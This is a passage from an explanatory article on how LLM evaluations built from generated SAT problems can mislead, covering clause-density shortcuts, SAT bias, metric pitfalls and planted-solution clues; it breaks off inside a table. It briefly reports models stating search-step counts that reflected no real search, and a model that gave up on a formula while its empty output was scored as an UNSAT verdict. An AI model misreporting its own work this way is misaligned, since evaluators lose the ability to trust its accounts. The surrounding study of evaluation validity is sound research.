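# Why LLM evaluation on generated combinatorial problems can mislead: distribution shift, format cues and length confounds

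## What generated problem sets are and what a score on them is meant to show

A generated problem set is a collection of test questions written by a computer program. Researchers use these sets to measure how well large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reason. Most of the questions come from logic and combinatorics. For example, a model may have to decide whether some assignment of true and false values makes a formula true, determine whether a path connects two points in a graph, or complete a grid puzzle. The program and the probability distribution it samples from are together called the *generator*, and each problem it produces is an *instance*.

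The main advantage of generated problems is that models are unlikely to have seen them before. The questions and answers of fixed exams circulate on the internet, and models train on that text, so a model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. This problem motivated *BeyondBench* (2025), a suite of generated reasoning tasks. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) describe a library of more than 100 generators and give two further advantages. A program can check every answer without a human judge, and an evaluator can set the difficulty through parameters such as the number of nodes in a graph. Some of their parameters change only the presentation, such as variable names and number formats, and are supposed to leave the difficulty unchanged. That holds for a conventional algorithm, but it has to be tested for a language model.

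Researchers were testing algorithms on randomly generated problems before language models existed. Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, ran a conventional algorithm on several million random problems and found it hard to imagine collecting that many in any other way. Their deeper reason was that real problems have structure a clever algorithm can exploit, and if someone could remove all of it, what remained would need search and would presumably look random. Much testing of language models rests on a similar hope that, because a random formula has no story to recall and common sense doesn't help with it, a model should have to work out the right answer.

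### One formula, solved by hand

Boolean satisfiability is the problem about which theory has most to offer here. Its variables take the values true and false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, x₁ or ¬x₁. A *clause* joins literals with "or" (∨), so it holds when at least one of them is true. A formula in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF) joins clauses with "and" (∧), so all of them must hold at once. If some assignment of true and false meets every clause, the formula is satisfiable, or SAT; if none does, it is unsatisfiable, or UNSAT. When every clause has exactly three literals, the problem is 3-SAT. Here is an instance with three variables and five clauses:

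(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃)

Setting x₁ to false satisfies the last two clauses, because they contain ¬x₁. The others lose their first literal and become x₂ ∨ x₃, ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ and ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃. If x₂ is true, ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ requires x₃ to be true, but ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ requires it to be false. Solver designers call this a conflict, and the number of conflicts is one measure of how hard an instance is. With x₁ false, x₂ must therefore be false too. Then x₂ ∨ x₃ requires x₃ to be true, and this assignment satisfies every clause.

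The assignment false, false, true is a *witness*, which anyone can check against the five clauses in a few seconds without knowing where it came from. The word "SAT" alone is a *verdict*, which a model can produce by guessing.

A clause fails under exactly one setting of its three variables, the one that makes all three literals false. Three variables have eight possible assignments, and each of the five clauses rules out a different one, which leaves three: the witness above, true-false-false, and true-true-true. Adding the three clauses that rule those out makes the formula UNSAT. A single assignment can't prove UNSAT, because the proof has to cover all eight. Under the *Output Format* rules of SAT Competition, an annual contest for solvers, a solver supports a SAT answer with a list of literals, while an UNSAT answer in the main track needs a proof file, which a separate program checks.

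Solvers, and many prompts, take formulas in a plain text format that goes back to DIMACS's *Satisfiability Suggested Format* (1993), a proposal from a research centre for discrete mathematics at Rutgers University. The formula above becomes:

```
p cnf 3 5
1 2 3 0
1 -2 3 0
1 -2 -3 0
-1 2 -3 0
-1 -2 3 0
```

The header gives the number of variables and then the number of clauses. In each clause, a number stands for a variable, a minus sign negates it, and a zero marks the end. Here the header is enough to show that the formula is SAT, because each clause over three different variables excludes only one of the eight assignments, and there are only five clauses. With more variables, each such clause still excludes one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with seven or fewer of them is always SAT.

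### Random 3-SAT and its phase transition

The usual way to generate 3-SAT instances comes from *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992). The generator fixes the number of variables n and the number of clauses m. For each clause, it picks three different variables at random and negates each one with probability one half. Crawford and Auton used the same method and did not check for duplicate clauses. The most important quantity is the *clause density*, α = m/n.

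A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8 and all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m, so the expected number of satisfying assignments among the 2^n possible ones is 2^n(7/8)^m. When α exceeds about 5.19, this number approaches zero as n grows, so large random formulas are almost surely UNSAT. The actual switch to UNSAT happens at a lower density because satisfying assignments are concentrated in some formulas, which keeps the average high even when many formulas have none. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 220,000 satisfying assignments per instance, yet nearly half of the instances have none.

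Large formulas switch from almost always SAT to almost always UNSAT in a narrow range near α = 4.27, a change called the *phase transition*. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, explains the recent proofs, first by Carenini and then by OpenAI, that for every clause length of three or more the switch happens at a fixed density as n grows. For 3-SAT, statistical physics predicts a value of about 4.267, but this exact value has not been proved. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, proved that the transition lies no higher than 4.268, and the best proven lower bound is 3.52.

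All of that concerns large n, but the formulas people put into prompts are often tiny. A three-variable formula stays SAT until all eight possible clauses have appeared, which puts its 50% point between 19 and 20 random clauses, a density of about 6.4. Crawford and Auton measured the 50% point at roughly 91 clauses for 20 variables (4.55) and 854 for 200 variables (4.27). Between 20 and 300 variables they fitted the curve m = 4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3), which later researchers have used to set instances at the 50% point. The change from mostly SAT to mostly UNSAT is also much more gradual in small formulas. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave language models formulas of at most ten variables, and at that size 4.27 is a poor estimate of the 50% point.

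Problems at the phase transition are also the hardest for conventional solvers. Most of these solvers search as in the worked example: set a variable, follow the consequences, and back up at a dead end. With few clauses there are many solutions, and the solver soon finds one. With very many clauses contradictions appear early, so the solver can rule out whole branches after a few steps. Crawford and Auton describe the problems in between as having few solutions but many partial ones, so the solver goes a long way down a branch before the branch fails. Difficulty therefore follows an easy-hard-easy curve that peaks near the 50% point, and the peak rises steeply with problem size. *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition* (Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2012) found that beyond 200 variables, a strong solver's median running time at the transition multiplied by about 2.3 with every 25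 extra variables, reaching ten hours at 600 variables.

3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The obvious algorithm tries all 2^n assignments of n variables. Many computer scientists long assumed that every algorithm must take time exponential in n. This assumption is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It is now false, because two algorithms, by OpenAI and Anthropic, run in slightly less than exponential time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) discuss the consequences in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. These algorithms change nothing for an evaluation set. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential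 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm and still estimated that it overtakes older methods only at about 2^420 clauses, even for formulas with just one clause per variable.

### The argument from score to skill

An evaluator samples a few hundred formulas, a solver labels each one SAT or UNSAT, and the model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* when they ask what a test score is evidence of. The construct is the ability being tested, which nobody can measure directly the way one measures height. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to LLM benchmarks, defining validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about what the evaluator set out to measure. They reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that 53.4% offered any evidence of validity.

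For generated combinatorial problems the thing of interest is usually search, in a broad sense that includes any derivation ruling out many possibilities at once. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The instances are new to the model.
2. The labels are right.
3. No method short of search answers the instances.
4. The score depends on nothing but the correctness of the answers.
5. Therefore a high score shows that the model searches, and a low score shows that it does not.

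Newness is the premise that generators satisfy best, at least in the literal sense. With 20 variables there are 9,120 possible clauses, and so about 10^360 possible lists of 91 clauses. No training corpus contains a noticeable fraction of those. (With three variables there are only eight possible clauses and 255 non-empty sets of them, so a model could well have seen every one in training.) But a new instance can still come from a familiar distribution. A model trained on a million earlier draws from the same generator has seen many similar formulas, even though it has never seen this one. Changing the sampling method while keeping the problem the same can show how much that familiarity helped.

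Because a solver computes the labels, SAT and UNSAT labels are almost guaranteed to be correct. Grading is less reliable when the question asks for a solution. The worked formula has three satisfying assignments, and a grader that compares the answer with one stored assignment would mark the other two wrong. *BeyondBench* accepts every valid solution for this reason. A generator may also produce puzzles that have no solution, and a grader that requires one then marks every response wrong.

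Most of the known confounds, meaning properties that could explain the score in place of the skill, concern the claim that the problems can be solved only by search. Clause density is often enough to predict whether a formula is satisfiable, and the share of satisfiable formulas in the set can be too. Some generators choose a solution first and build the formula around it, and this *planted* solution can leave statistical traces in the clauses. Yes-or-no questions add to the problem, because a guess on a balanced set is right half the time even when the formula contains no clue.

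Although 3-SAT is NP-complete, not every instance needs search. NP-completeness concerns the worst instances of a problem as their size grows, and Crawford and Auton warned that a worst-case result is relatively uninformative about a problem in practice. The five-clause formula above is an instance of an NP-complete problem, but its header is enough to determine the answer.

A model that can reason correctly may still get a problem wrong for other reasons. More clauses make a longer prompt, so a model may fail a large formula because it loses track of the text. Hard instances may need long answers, and a model that reaches its limit on tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) gets no credit even if its search was going well. Wording can matter too, since the same formula can be written as DIMACS lines or as a story; Hazra and colleagues also posed theirs as a puzzle about which dishes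 to order for people with likes and dislikes. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require specific output formats that can themselves be hard for models, and they advise testing that skill separately.

To infer from a high score that a model searches, an evaluator mostly needs instances that are new and hard to solve by guessing. A low score supports the opposite inference only if the labels are correct and nothing else has lowered the score. A test can therefore support one inference but not the other. It can also fail to support either, if it is too easy to show that a model searches and too badly built to show that a weaker model doesn't.

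### Surface features, shortcuts and confounds

People use these words loosely. Hazra and colleagues, for example, write of "statistical shortcuts" without defining them. It helps to keep the terms apart.

A *surface feature* is a property you can read off an instance without solving it, such as its length, its clause count, or how often each literal appears. The 3 and the 5 in the DIMACS header are both surface features. Every instance has surface features, and their presence is not a flaw.

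A *shortcut* is a rule that turns surface features into answers and works only on some distributions. "Answer SAT if there are fewer than eight clauses" never fails when every clause has three different variables. It can fail when shorter clauses are allowed, since x₁ ∧ ¬x₁ has only two clauses and is UNSAT. "Answer SAT if the density is below 4.27" does well on large random 3-SAT formulas spread over many densities. Crawford and Auton warned against applying it elsewhere, because in formulas that encode, say, a scheduling problem, the density at which satisfiability switches may be unrelated to the one for random formulas.

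A *confound* is a property of the test's design that varies together with the property under study, so that either could explain the score. Suppose an evaluator raises the number of variables while holding α at 4.27. The formulas get harder for a solver, the prompt gets longer, and accuracy falls. The cause could be the harder formulas, the longer prompt or the extra writing the model has to do. This example involves no shortcut. A confound can also be something a reader can't see on the page, such as the number of satisfying assignments, which falls as density rises.

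A model's bias toward one answer can raise or lower its score, depending on the mix of problems. A model that always answers SAT scores 90% on a set in which nine out of ten formulas are satisfiable, and 10% on a set in which only one out of ten is. Neither score shows whether the model can search.

What a score shows also depends on whether the model has trained on the generator's output. Such a model can learn the generator's statistics, including ones its programmer never noticed, and keeping the test instances separate does not prevent this. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generated benchmark about arguments that further information can defeat, comes with a training pool, a held-out test set for the trained model and a frozen public benchmark of 1,440 instances, with no overlap between them. This separation rules out memorised instances, but if the training and test sets follow the same recipe, a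 rule that exploits the recipe will work on both.

A model that only receives the problem in a prompt has no such opportunity. Its answers depend on its earlier training, which may have biased it towards saying that a solution exists and may well have included the number 4.27. It has no way to infer that this generator makes seven in ten formulas satisfiable unless the prompt contains examples that reveal this. In practice, the two cases are hard to tell apart. Stojanovski and colleagues released their generators publicly so that people would train models on them, and an outsider who prompts a commercial model with instances from a public generator may have no way of knowing whether the developer has already trained the model on that generator's problems.

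## Guessing satisfiability from clause counts and base rates

A 3-SAT formula with seven or fewer clauses is always SAT, whatever the clauses contain. With enough clauses, guessing UNSAT is almost as safe, and a short calculation shows how many are needed.

### The first-moment bound

For random formulas with n variables and m clauses, the average number of satisfying assignments is, as before,

E = 2^n (7/8)^m

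This average also limits how many formulas can be SAT. Each SAT formula has at least one satisfying assignment and each UNSAT formula has none, so the share of SAT formulas can't be larger than E. Mathematicians call this the first-moment method, the first moment being the average. Taking logarithms, E falls below 1 when

m/n > ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19

With 75 variables, that means at least 390 clauses. At a density of 5.5 (413 clauses after rounding), E is about 0.04, so at most about 4% of these formulas are SAT. Someone who reads only the DIMACS header and always answers UNSAT will be right at least 95% of the time. Each additional clause multiplies the bound by 7/8, so ten more clauses lower it to about 1%.

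The true share is lower still, because a few formulas with very many solutions pull the average up. *A new upper bound for 3-SAT* (Díaz, Kirousis and colleagues, 2008) recounts how mathematicians reduced this effect. They first counted only the satisfying assignments that fail if any single false variable is switched to true. Every satisfiable formula has at least one, because switching variables from false to true in any solution, for as long as the formula still holds, leads to one. These assignments are fewer than all the solutions, so their average gives a tighter limit, and refinements of the idea lowered the bound from 5.19 to 4.571. Untypical formulas were still inflating the average, so mathematicians then considered only formulas in which the numbers of positive and negated occurrences of each variable follow the typical pattern, which lowered the bound to 4.506. The balance between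 positive and negated literals therefore carries some information about satisfiability even when the clause count is fixed.

### What a clause-count rule scores on a mixed set

Suppose an evaluator generates 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities. The SAT shares in this table are invented for illustration, but they fall roughly as the theory predicts.

| Density α | Clauses | Average number of solutions | SAT share (illustrative) | Clause-count rule correct | "Always SAT" correct |
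|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 263 | 21 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4.0 | 300 | 150,000 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 4.5 | 338 | 950 | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 5.0 | 375 | 6.8 | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 5.5 | 413 | 0.04 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All | | | 44% | 90% | 44% |

The clause-count rule answers SAT for formulas with fewer than 323 clauses and UNSAT for the rest, because the 50% point for 75 variables on Crawford and Auton's curve is about 323. It classifies 1,440 of the 1,600 formulas (90%) correctly without using the contents of any clause. A model that scored 75% on this set would do far better than a coin flip but still score 15 points below this rule.

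Always answering SAT scores 44%, or 72% if the evaluator drops the two highest densities. A developer who tests one model on each set could easily mistake this difference for an improvement.

The last two columns show how accuracy changes as clauses are added. The accuracy of always answering SAT falls steadily, which could be mistaken for a model that solves loosely constrained problems and fails on tightly constrained ones. The clause-count rule is highly accurate at the lowest and highest clause counts and less accurate in between. Conventional solvers' running times show the same easy-hard-easy pattern, so finding it in a model's accuracy does not establish that the model searches.

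Real test sets have these imbalances too. In the 3-SAT data of Hazra and colleagues, UNSAT formulas have more clauses and higher densities on average, which is unavoidable when densities range from 1 to 11. Only 4,860 of the 29,600 formulas in their 2-SAT set, which has two literals per clause, are satisfiable, so always answering UNSAT would be right 84% of the time. In SimpleLogic, a generated set of deduction problems, the number of rules also partly predicts the answer.

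### Does sampling at the 50% point remove the problem?

The obvious fix is to generate every formula at the density where half are SAT. If all formulas have the same n and m, the header no longer distinguishes them, and giving the same answer every time scores about 50%. But the evaluator has to find the 50% point separately for each n, because using 4.27 throughout would leave the smaller formulas mostly SAT and make the number of variables a clue.

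Generating formulas at the 50% point, where half are expected to be satisfiable, can stop a model from using clause counts and base rates (the shares of SAT and UNSAT in the set) if done properly, but it does not make the formulas unguessable. Xu and colleagues generated 1,000 formulas at this point for each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables in steps of 25, and trained a classifier to predict SAT or UNSAT from 61 features computable without solving the formula. Seven features describe the problem's size, 29 describe graphs that link variables and clauses, 13 describe the balance of positive and negated literals, six measure how close the formula is to an easy class called Horn formulas, and six come from a relaxed version of the problem that allows fractional truth values.

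In earlier work they had reached 86% accuracy on 400-variable formulas, but some of the features came from short solver runs, which occasionally solved the formula outright. This time they left those features out. They also wanted to check that predictability wasn't limited to small formulas. Their classifier was a decision forest, in which 99 simple yes-or-no trees vote. They trained it on 60% of the formulas of each size, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 25 random splits.

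Median accuracy was mostly between 70% and 75%, with a low of 68.2% at 200 variables and a high of 76.2% at 575. The forest misclassified SAT formulas as UNSAT about as often as the reverse, so its advantage did not come from favouring one answer. Its advantage also did not shrink as the formulas grew. Of the 210 comparisons between two sizes, accuracy was significantly higher on the larger formulas in 133 and significantly lower in only 21.

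Most of the information was in two features, one of which is easy to calculate by hand. For each variable, we take the share of its occurrences that are positive and measure how far this is from one half. We then average these distances over all variables and double the result. The value is 0 if every variable appears equally often with and without negation, and 1 if each appears in only one form. In the five-clause formula solved earlier, x₁ and x₃ each appear three times positively and twice negated, and x₂ appears twice positively and three times negated, so the value is 0.2.

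The other feature uses the relaxed problem, in which a variable may take any value between 0 and 1 and the literals of each clause must add up to at least 1. Setting every variable to one half meets these conditions, because three halves exceed 1, so solving the relaxation can never prove a 3-SAT formula UNSAT. But its best solution is still informative. Xu and colleagues measured how far each variable's value in that solution was from the nearest whole number, and how much those distances varied across the formula.

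With these two features they built a tree that has only three outcomes, and trained it on 25,000 formulas of 100 variables:

1. If the distances vary more than average, answer SAT.
2. If they vary less and the literals are fairly balanced, answer UNSAT.
3. If they vary less and the literals are unbalanced, answer SAT.

The small tree was right more than 65% of the time at every size up to 600 variables, and Xu and colleagues conjectured that it would stay more accurate than chance however large the formulas became. Its UNSAT answers were the most reliable, at 70–80%, while the third outcome was right only about half the time. The full forest, trained only on 100-variable formulas, did about as well on larger ones as forests trained on those sizes, and often better. Before each transfer, the researchers rescaled the features using other formulas of the new size. Anyone with the generator can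 do that, but a language model given a single formula in a prompt can't.

In *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning* (2020), Cameron, Chen and colleagues gave neural networks the raw formulas, with exactly 5,000 SAT and 5,000 UNSAT instances at each of 11 sizes. Two kinds of network that ignore the order of clauses and variables averaged about 79% accuracy, compared with 73% for a forest using the hand-made features. One of them, trained only on 100-variable formulas, reached 81% on 600-variable formulas. A convolutional network, which depends on the order in which the formula is laid out, never got above 50.5%.

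That failure matters for language models, which read a formula as an ordered string of text. A clue in the data helps only a learner that can pick it up, and neither experiment shows that any language model uses literal balance, let alone fractional solutions. They show that roughly 70–80% accuracy is attainable on a perfectly balanced set of hard formulas without searching for a satisfying assignment or proving that none exists.

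### Feature-only baselines

Such a benchmark therefore needs a feature-only baseline as well as a coin-flip one. The evaluator draws extra formulas from the same generator, trains a simple classifier on their surface features, and reports its accuracy on the test formulas. The simplest version uses only the numbers of variables and clauses. A better one adds literal counts, and the strongest would use the features of Xu and colleagues or a network like those of Cameron and colleagues. A model that scores 70% on 200 balanced formulas is very unlikely to be guessing at random, since the standard error is only about 3 points. But Xu and colleagues' forest scores 69.4% at 100 variables, so the model's score would be very little evidence that it searches for solutions.

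Benchmarks for language models often use random guessing as their only baseline. *SATBench* (2025), which turns formulas into word puzzles, compared its results with a random baseline of 50%. On its hard puzzles, the tested models averaged 53.3%, close enough to 50% that a better baseline would hardly change the interpretation. A better baseline could change how we interpret the score of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, which got 78.0% on the hard puzzles overall and 65.0% on the UNSAT ones. Whether 78% is impressive depends on how accurately a classifier could predict satisfiability from the lengths and counts in those puzzles, and the figures for uniform random 3-SAT may not apply to them.

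A feature-only baseline shows that a certain score is possible without search, but a model may still have reached that score by searching. The baseline also depends on its features and learner. The networks beat the older forest by about six points on the same kind of formula, so a low baseline may just mean that nobody has found the clue yet. Xu and colleagues found that when nearly all the trees in their forest agreed, the forest was almost always right, and when the votes split evenly, it did little better than chance. An evaluator could partly check whether a model relies on the known clues by reporting its accuracy separately on the evenly split formulas, where those clues help least.

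### Language models that mostly answer SAT

The guessers so far have been rules and classifiers trained for the job. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tests twelve language models. Its first experiment has the same layout as the table above, with 320 random 75-variable formulas at each of the densities 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. The formulas were labeled using MiniSat, a conventional solver. Each model was prompted to work step by step and then output a verdict, the number of branches and conflicts in its search, and values for the variables if it found the formula satisfiable. GPT-5, the strongest of the twelve, dates from August 2025, so these results are for models more than a year old.

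Most models kept answering SAT at a high, nearly constant rate as clause density rose, even where almost every formula was UNSAT. This tendency is called SAT bias. Only GPT-5's rate of SAT answers followed the general downward trend in the true share of satisfiable formulas, and it fell later and much more gradually. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was somewhat sensitive to density and leaned towards UNSAT more than the other models did.

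Accuracy then followed the label mix, much as in the "always SAT" column of the table. At a density of 3.5, most models scored close to 100%. At 5.0 and above, most fell towards zero, with GPT-5 and o1 well above the rest. Formulas at 5.5 are easier for a conventional solver than those near the transition, so always answering SAT explains a drop that continues to the highest density better than difficulty does.

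The solver's branch count peaked near the transition, while the counts that the models reported for their own search stayed low or moved erratically. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's counts rose clearly, and its SAT answers did not follow the true curve. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reported counts did not reflect the depth of any real search and excluded them as evidence.

In the second experiment they removed the advantage that SAT bias has at low density. They generated formulas with densities from 3.5 to 4.0, discarded the satisfiable ones, and kept 70 UNSAT formulas at each of 13 sizes from 5 to 140 variables, though they stopped testing some models before the largest sizes. Accuracy declined as formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables on. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did consistently better than the general-purpose models, some of which failed almost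 completely. GPT-3.5 Turbo is hard to place because they list it among the exceptions to SAT bias in the first experiment, but among the models that almost never recognise an UNSAT formula in the second.

This design catches a model that always answers SAT, which would score zero, but a model that always answers UNSAT would score 100%, so some of o1's success may come from its lean toward UNSAT. The kind of formula also changes as n grows. With 5 variables and 20 clauses, the average number of solutions is about 2, and UNSAT formulas are common. With 140 variables and 560 clauses, the average is about 4.7 billion, so the UNSAT formulas that pass the filter are rare exceptions. The decline with size therefore mixes the effect of more variables with the effects of less typical formulas and longer prompts. Zhang and colleagues later paired each UNSAT formula with a nearly identical SAT one,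 which penalizes both constant answers equally.

Other studies have found the same bias with different formulas and prompts. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, on generated UNSAT 2-SAT formulas of 5 to 100 clauses. The model recognised at most 20% of them as UNSAT at any length, and none of the shortest. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026), Llama3-70B's accuracy was 52.6% on SAT formulas and 15.9% on UNSAT ones, even though a SAT answer earned credit only with a valid assignment. The model wrongly claimed SAT in 80% of its completed answers to UNSAT formulas.

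Sourav and Balwani read the models' written reasoning and found that, on UNSAT formulas, the models tended to propose an assignment and check it, when the task called for splitting into cases and deriving a contradiction in each. This may explain the false SAT answers, since proposing assignments gives no natural point at which to conclude that none exists, and overlooking one clause is enough to produce a false SAT. A prompt that told Llama3-70B to split cases and look for contradictions raised its accuracy from 13.3% to 85.0%. But all the formulas in that comparison were UNSAT, so the rise alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned better or just answered UNSAT more readily.

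### Why accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient mislead

Researchers who know that accuracy depends on the label mix often turn to other measures. With SAT as the "positive" class, there are four possible outcomes: true positives (TP, SAT formulas called SAT), false positives (FP, UNSAT formulas called SAT), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). Precision is the share of the model's SAT answers that are right, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of SAT formulas that it finds, TP/(TP + FN). F1 combines the two:

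F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A model that always answers SAT has perfect recall on any set that contains SAT formulas, and its precision equals the SAT share. In the illustrative set, its F1 is 1.0 at density 3.5 and 0.92 at 4.0, which would look excellent in a results table. At 5.5 there are no SAT formulas, so recall is zero divided by zero. The F1 formula above then gives 0, while software that calculates F1 from precision and recall may leave a blank. If UNSAT is the positive class instead, precision is undefined because the model never answers UNSAT, and recall is also undefined at 3.5, where there are no UNSAT formulas. Zhang and colleagues plotted both versions, and both had gaps.

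The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect answers and 0 when answers and labels are unrelated. A model that always gives the same answer can't earn a good MCC, because a factor in its denominator is then zero and the coefficient is undefined. The MCC is also undefined when all the formulas at a given density have the same label, however good the model is. Zhang and colleagues' MCC plot is therefore missing many points, at densities where one would like to know how the models behaved.

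Pooling all five densities restores both labels and makes MCC usable, but it also makes the clause count a clue again. On the illustrative set, the clause-count rule has an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.80. MCC gives no credit for a fixed answer, but a rule that uses density can still score well because MCC is calculated only from answers and labels. Within a single density, the clause count is useless as a clue, but an uneven label mix can let a fixed answer score well on other metrics. To avoid both problems, an evaluator needs equal numbers of SAT and UNSAT formulas at each density and should report accuracy separately for each label.

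### A fixed habit or a density cue?

Most of the evidence suggests that models have a fixed default answer, not that they exploit clause density. A model with a fixed default gives the same answer at any density. A model that uses density as a cue answers SAT less often as density rises, even among formulas with the same label. A model that solves the formulas answers according to the label, and density matters only through the errors it makes. Varying the density while holding the label fixed would distinguish the three.

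The flat curves in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment fit the first description. If most of those models had applied the 4.27 rule, their SAT answers would have dropped sharply above the transition, and their accuracy at a clause-to-variable ratio of 5.5 would have been close to 100% instead of close to zero.

GPT-5's gradual decline could reflect either a weak density cue or partly successful solving, because the labels in that experiment change along with the density. The second experiment helps a little because all its formulas have low densities, where a density cue would favour SAT, so that cue can't explain the UNSAT formulas GPT-5 recognised. If a model fails on those UNSAT formulas, the second experiment can't show why, since a fixed habit of answering SAT and a density rule would give the same wrong answers.

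The best evidence for a density or length cue comes from Hazra and colleagues, who tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on much smaller formulas, with at most ten variables. The models did well at low and high densities and badly in between, and the researchers suggested that models may associate a long input with UNSAT. The clause-count rule would produce such a curve, but so would a weak solver that didn't use the cue, since the formulas in between are the hardest. When Hazra and colleagues separated the verdicts by true label, every model except DeepSeek R1 had trouble recognising UNSAT formulas, which again looks more like a bias toward answering SAT.

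One of their examples does show a model answering UNSAT after citing a formula's size. Given a ten-variable formula, it wrote that solving such a large and complex problem by hand was unfeasible, and returned an empty dictionary. The prompt defined an empty dictionary to mean that no satisfying assignment existed, so the grader could not tell giving up from a verdict of UNSAT. On a dense formula, this answer would usually have been marked correct.

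## Clues left in the instance by the program that generated it

Even when an evaluator fixes the clause count and balances the labels, the clauses can reveal the answers. This is usually caused by planting, in which the generator first picks an assignment and then keeps only clauses which that assignment satisfies.

Achlioptas, Jia and Moore (2005), in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, explain why solver designers wanted planted formulas. Many fast solvers use local search, which starts from a random assignment and changes one variable at a time to repair violated clauses. Local search can find a solution but can't prove that none exists, so when it fails, nobody knows whether the formula was UNSAT or the solver was weak. Researchers could remove the UNSAT formulas with an exhaustive solver, but that would limit them to formulas the exhaustive solver can handle. A planted formula is satisfiable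 by construction, at any size.

The formulas in prompts are so small that a solver can label them almost instantly, so planting a solution is mostly a convenience. It guarantees that a question asking for a solution has one. *BeyondBench* plants the solutions of its SAT tasks, which have 3 to 8 variables and 5 to 20 clauses.

### How a planted solution shows in the signs

Suppose the generator plants the witness from the worked example: x₁ false, x₂ false, x₃ true. Of the eight possible clauses over these variables, this assignment violates only x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, so the generator rejects that one. Of the remaining seven, four contain ¬x₁, which is true under the planted assignment, and three contain x₁. The other two variables split the same way. In a larger formula, each literal therefore agrees with the planted assignment with probability 4/7, or about 57%, compared with 50% without planting.

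At a density of 4.25, a variable occurs 12.75 times on average. If it occurs 13 times, there is a 70% chance that at least seven of those literals match the planted assignment. A majority vote, which sets each variable to its more frequent sign, therefore recovers about 70% of the planted values.

That is rarely enough to solve the formula, since 300 of 1,000 variables would still differ from the planted solution. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) write in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* that a majority vote solves naively planted formulas in linear time. But the vote alone needs many more clauses than this. With 1,000 variables, the expected number of wrong votes falls to about one only at a density of roughly 150.

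For local search, though, a partly correct assignment is useful. In the five-clause formula, x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ appear more often than their negations. Setting the variables accordingly to true, false, true violates one clause, ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, and changing any one of the three variables gives a solution.

The bias also helps a search that starts from a random assignment and never counts signs. At a density of 4.25, changing a variable to its planted value makes about 7.3 literals true and 5.5 false on average. In a quarter of cases, the clause's other two literals are both false, so the changed literal decides whether the clause is satisfied. The change thus repairs about 1.8 clauses and breaks about 1.4. A solver that usually picks changes with a net gain will tend to move towards the planted solution, and the average gain grows as it gets closer.

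Language models can use the same counts. Hazra and colleagues give an example in which a model, in its written reasoning, assigns values to variables by how often their literals occur. This heuristic is reasonable on any formula but works better on planted ones, so a model that solves planted formulas may do worse on other satisfiable formulas of the same size.

Planting can also reveal whether a formula is satisfiable. Suppose the SAT half of a test set is planted and the UNSAT half consists of ordinary random formulas, all at a density of 4.25. The squared difference between the numbers of positive and negated occurrences of a variable averages about 16.1 in the planted formulas and 12.75 in the others. By a normal approximation, a cutoff between these averages would correctly classify about 79% of 100-variable formulas and about 95% of 400-variable ones. Xu and colleagues' forest reached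 only 69.4% on 100-variable formulas without planted solutions.

### Planting an assignment and its opposite

Achlioptas and his co-authors removed the bias in single literals by planting an assignment together with its complement, in which every variable has the opposite value. The complement of the plant above is true, true, false, so the generator also rejects ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃. Six clauses remain, and each variable appears positively in three of them and negated in three. A majority vote is therefore tied for every variable, and from a random start, moving one variable towards either solution brings no gain on average.

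They compared these "2-hidden" formulas with "1-hidden" ones, which have a single plant, and with ordinary random ("0-hidden") formulas. They used four solvers:

| Solver | Formulas | 1-hidden | 2-hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| WalkSAT, a local search | 10,000 variables, densities 3.7–5.5 | Much easier than 2-hidden | As hard as 0-hidden below the transition |
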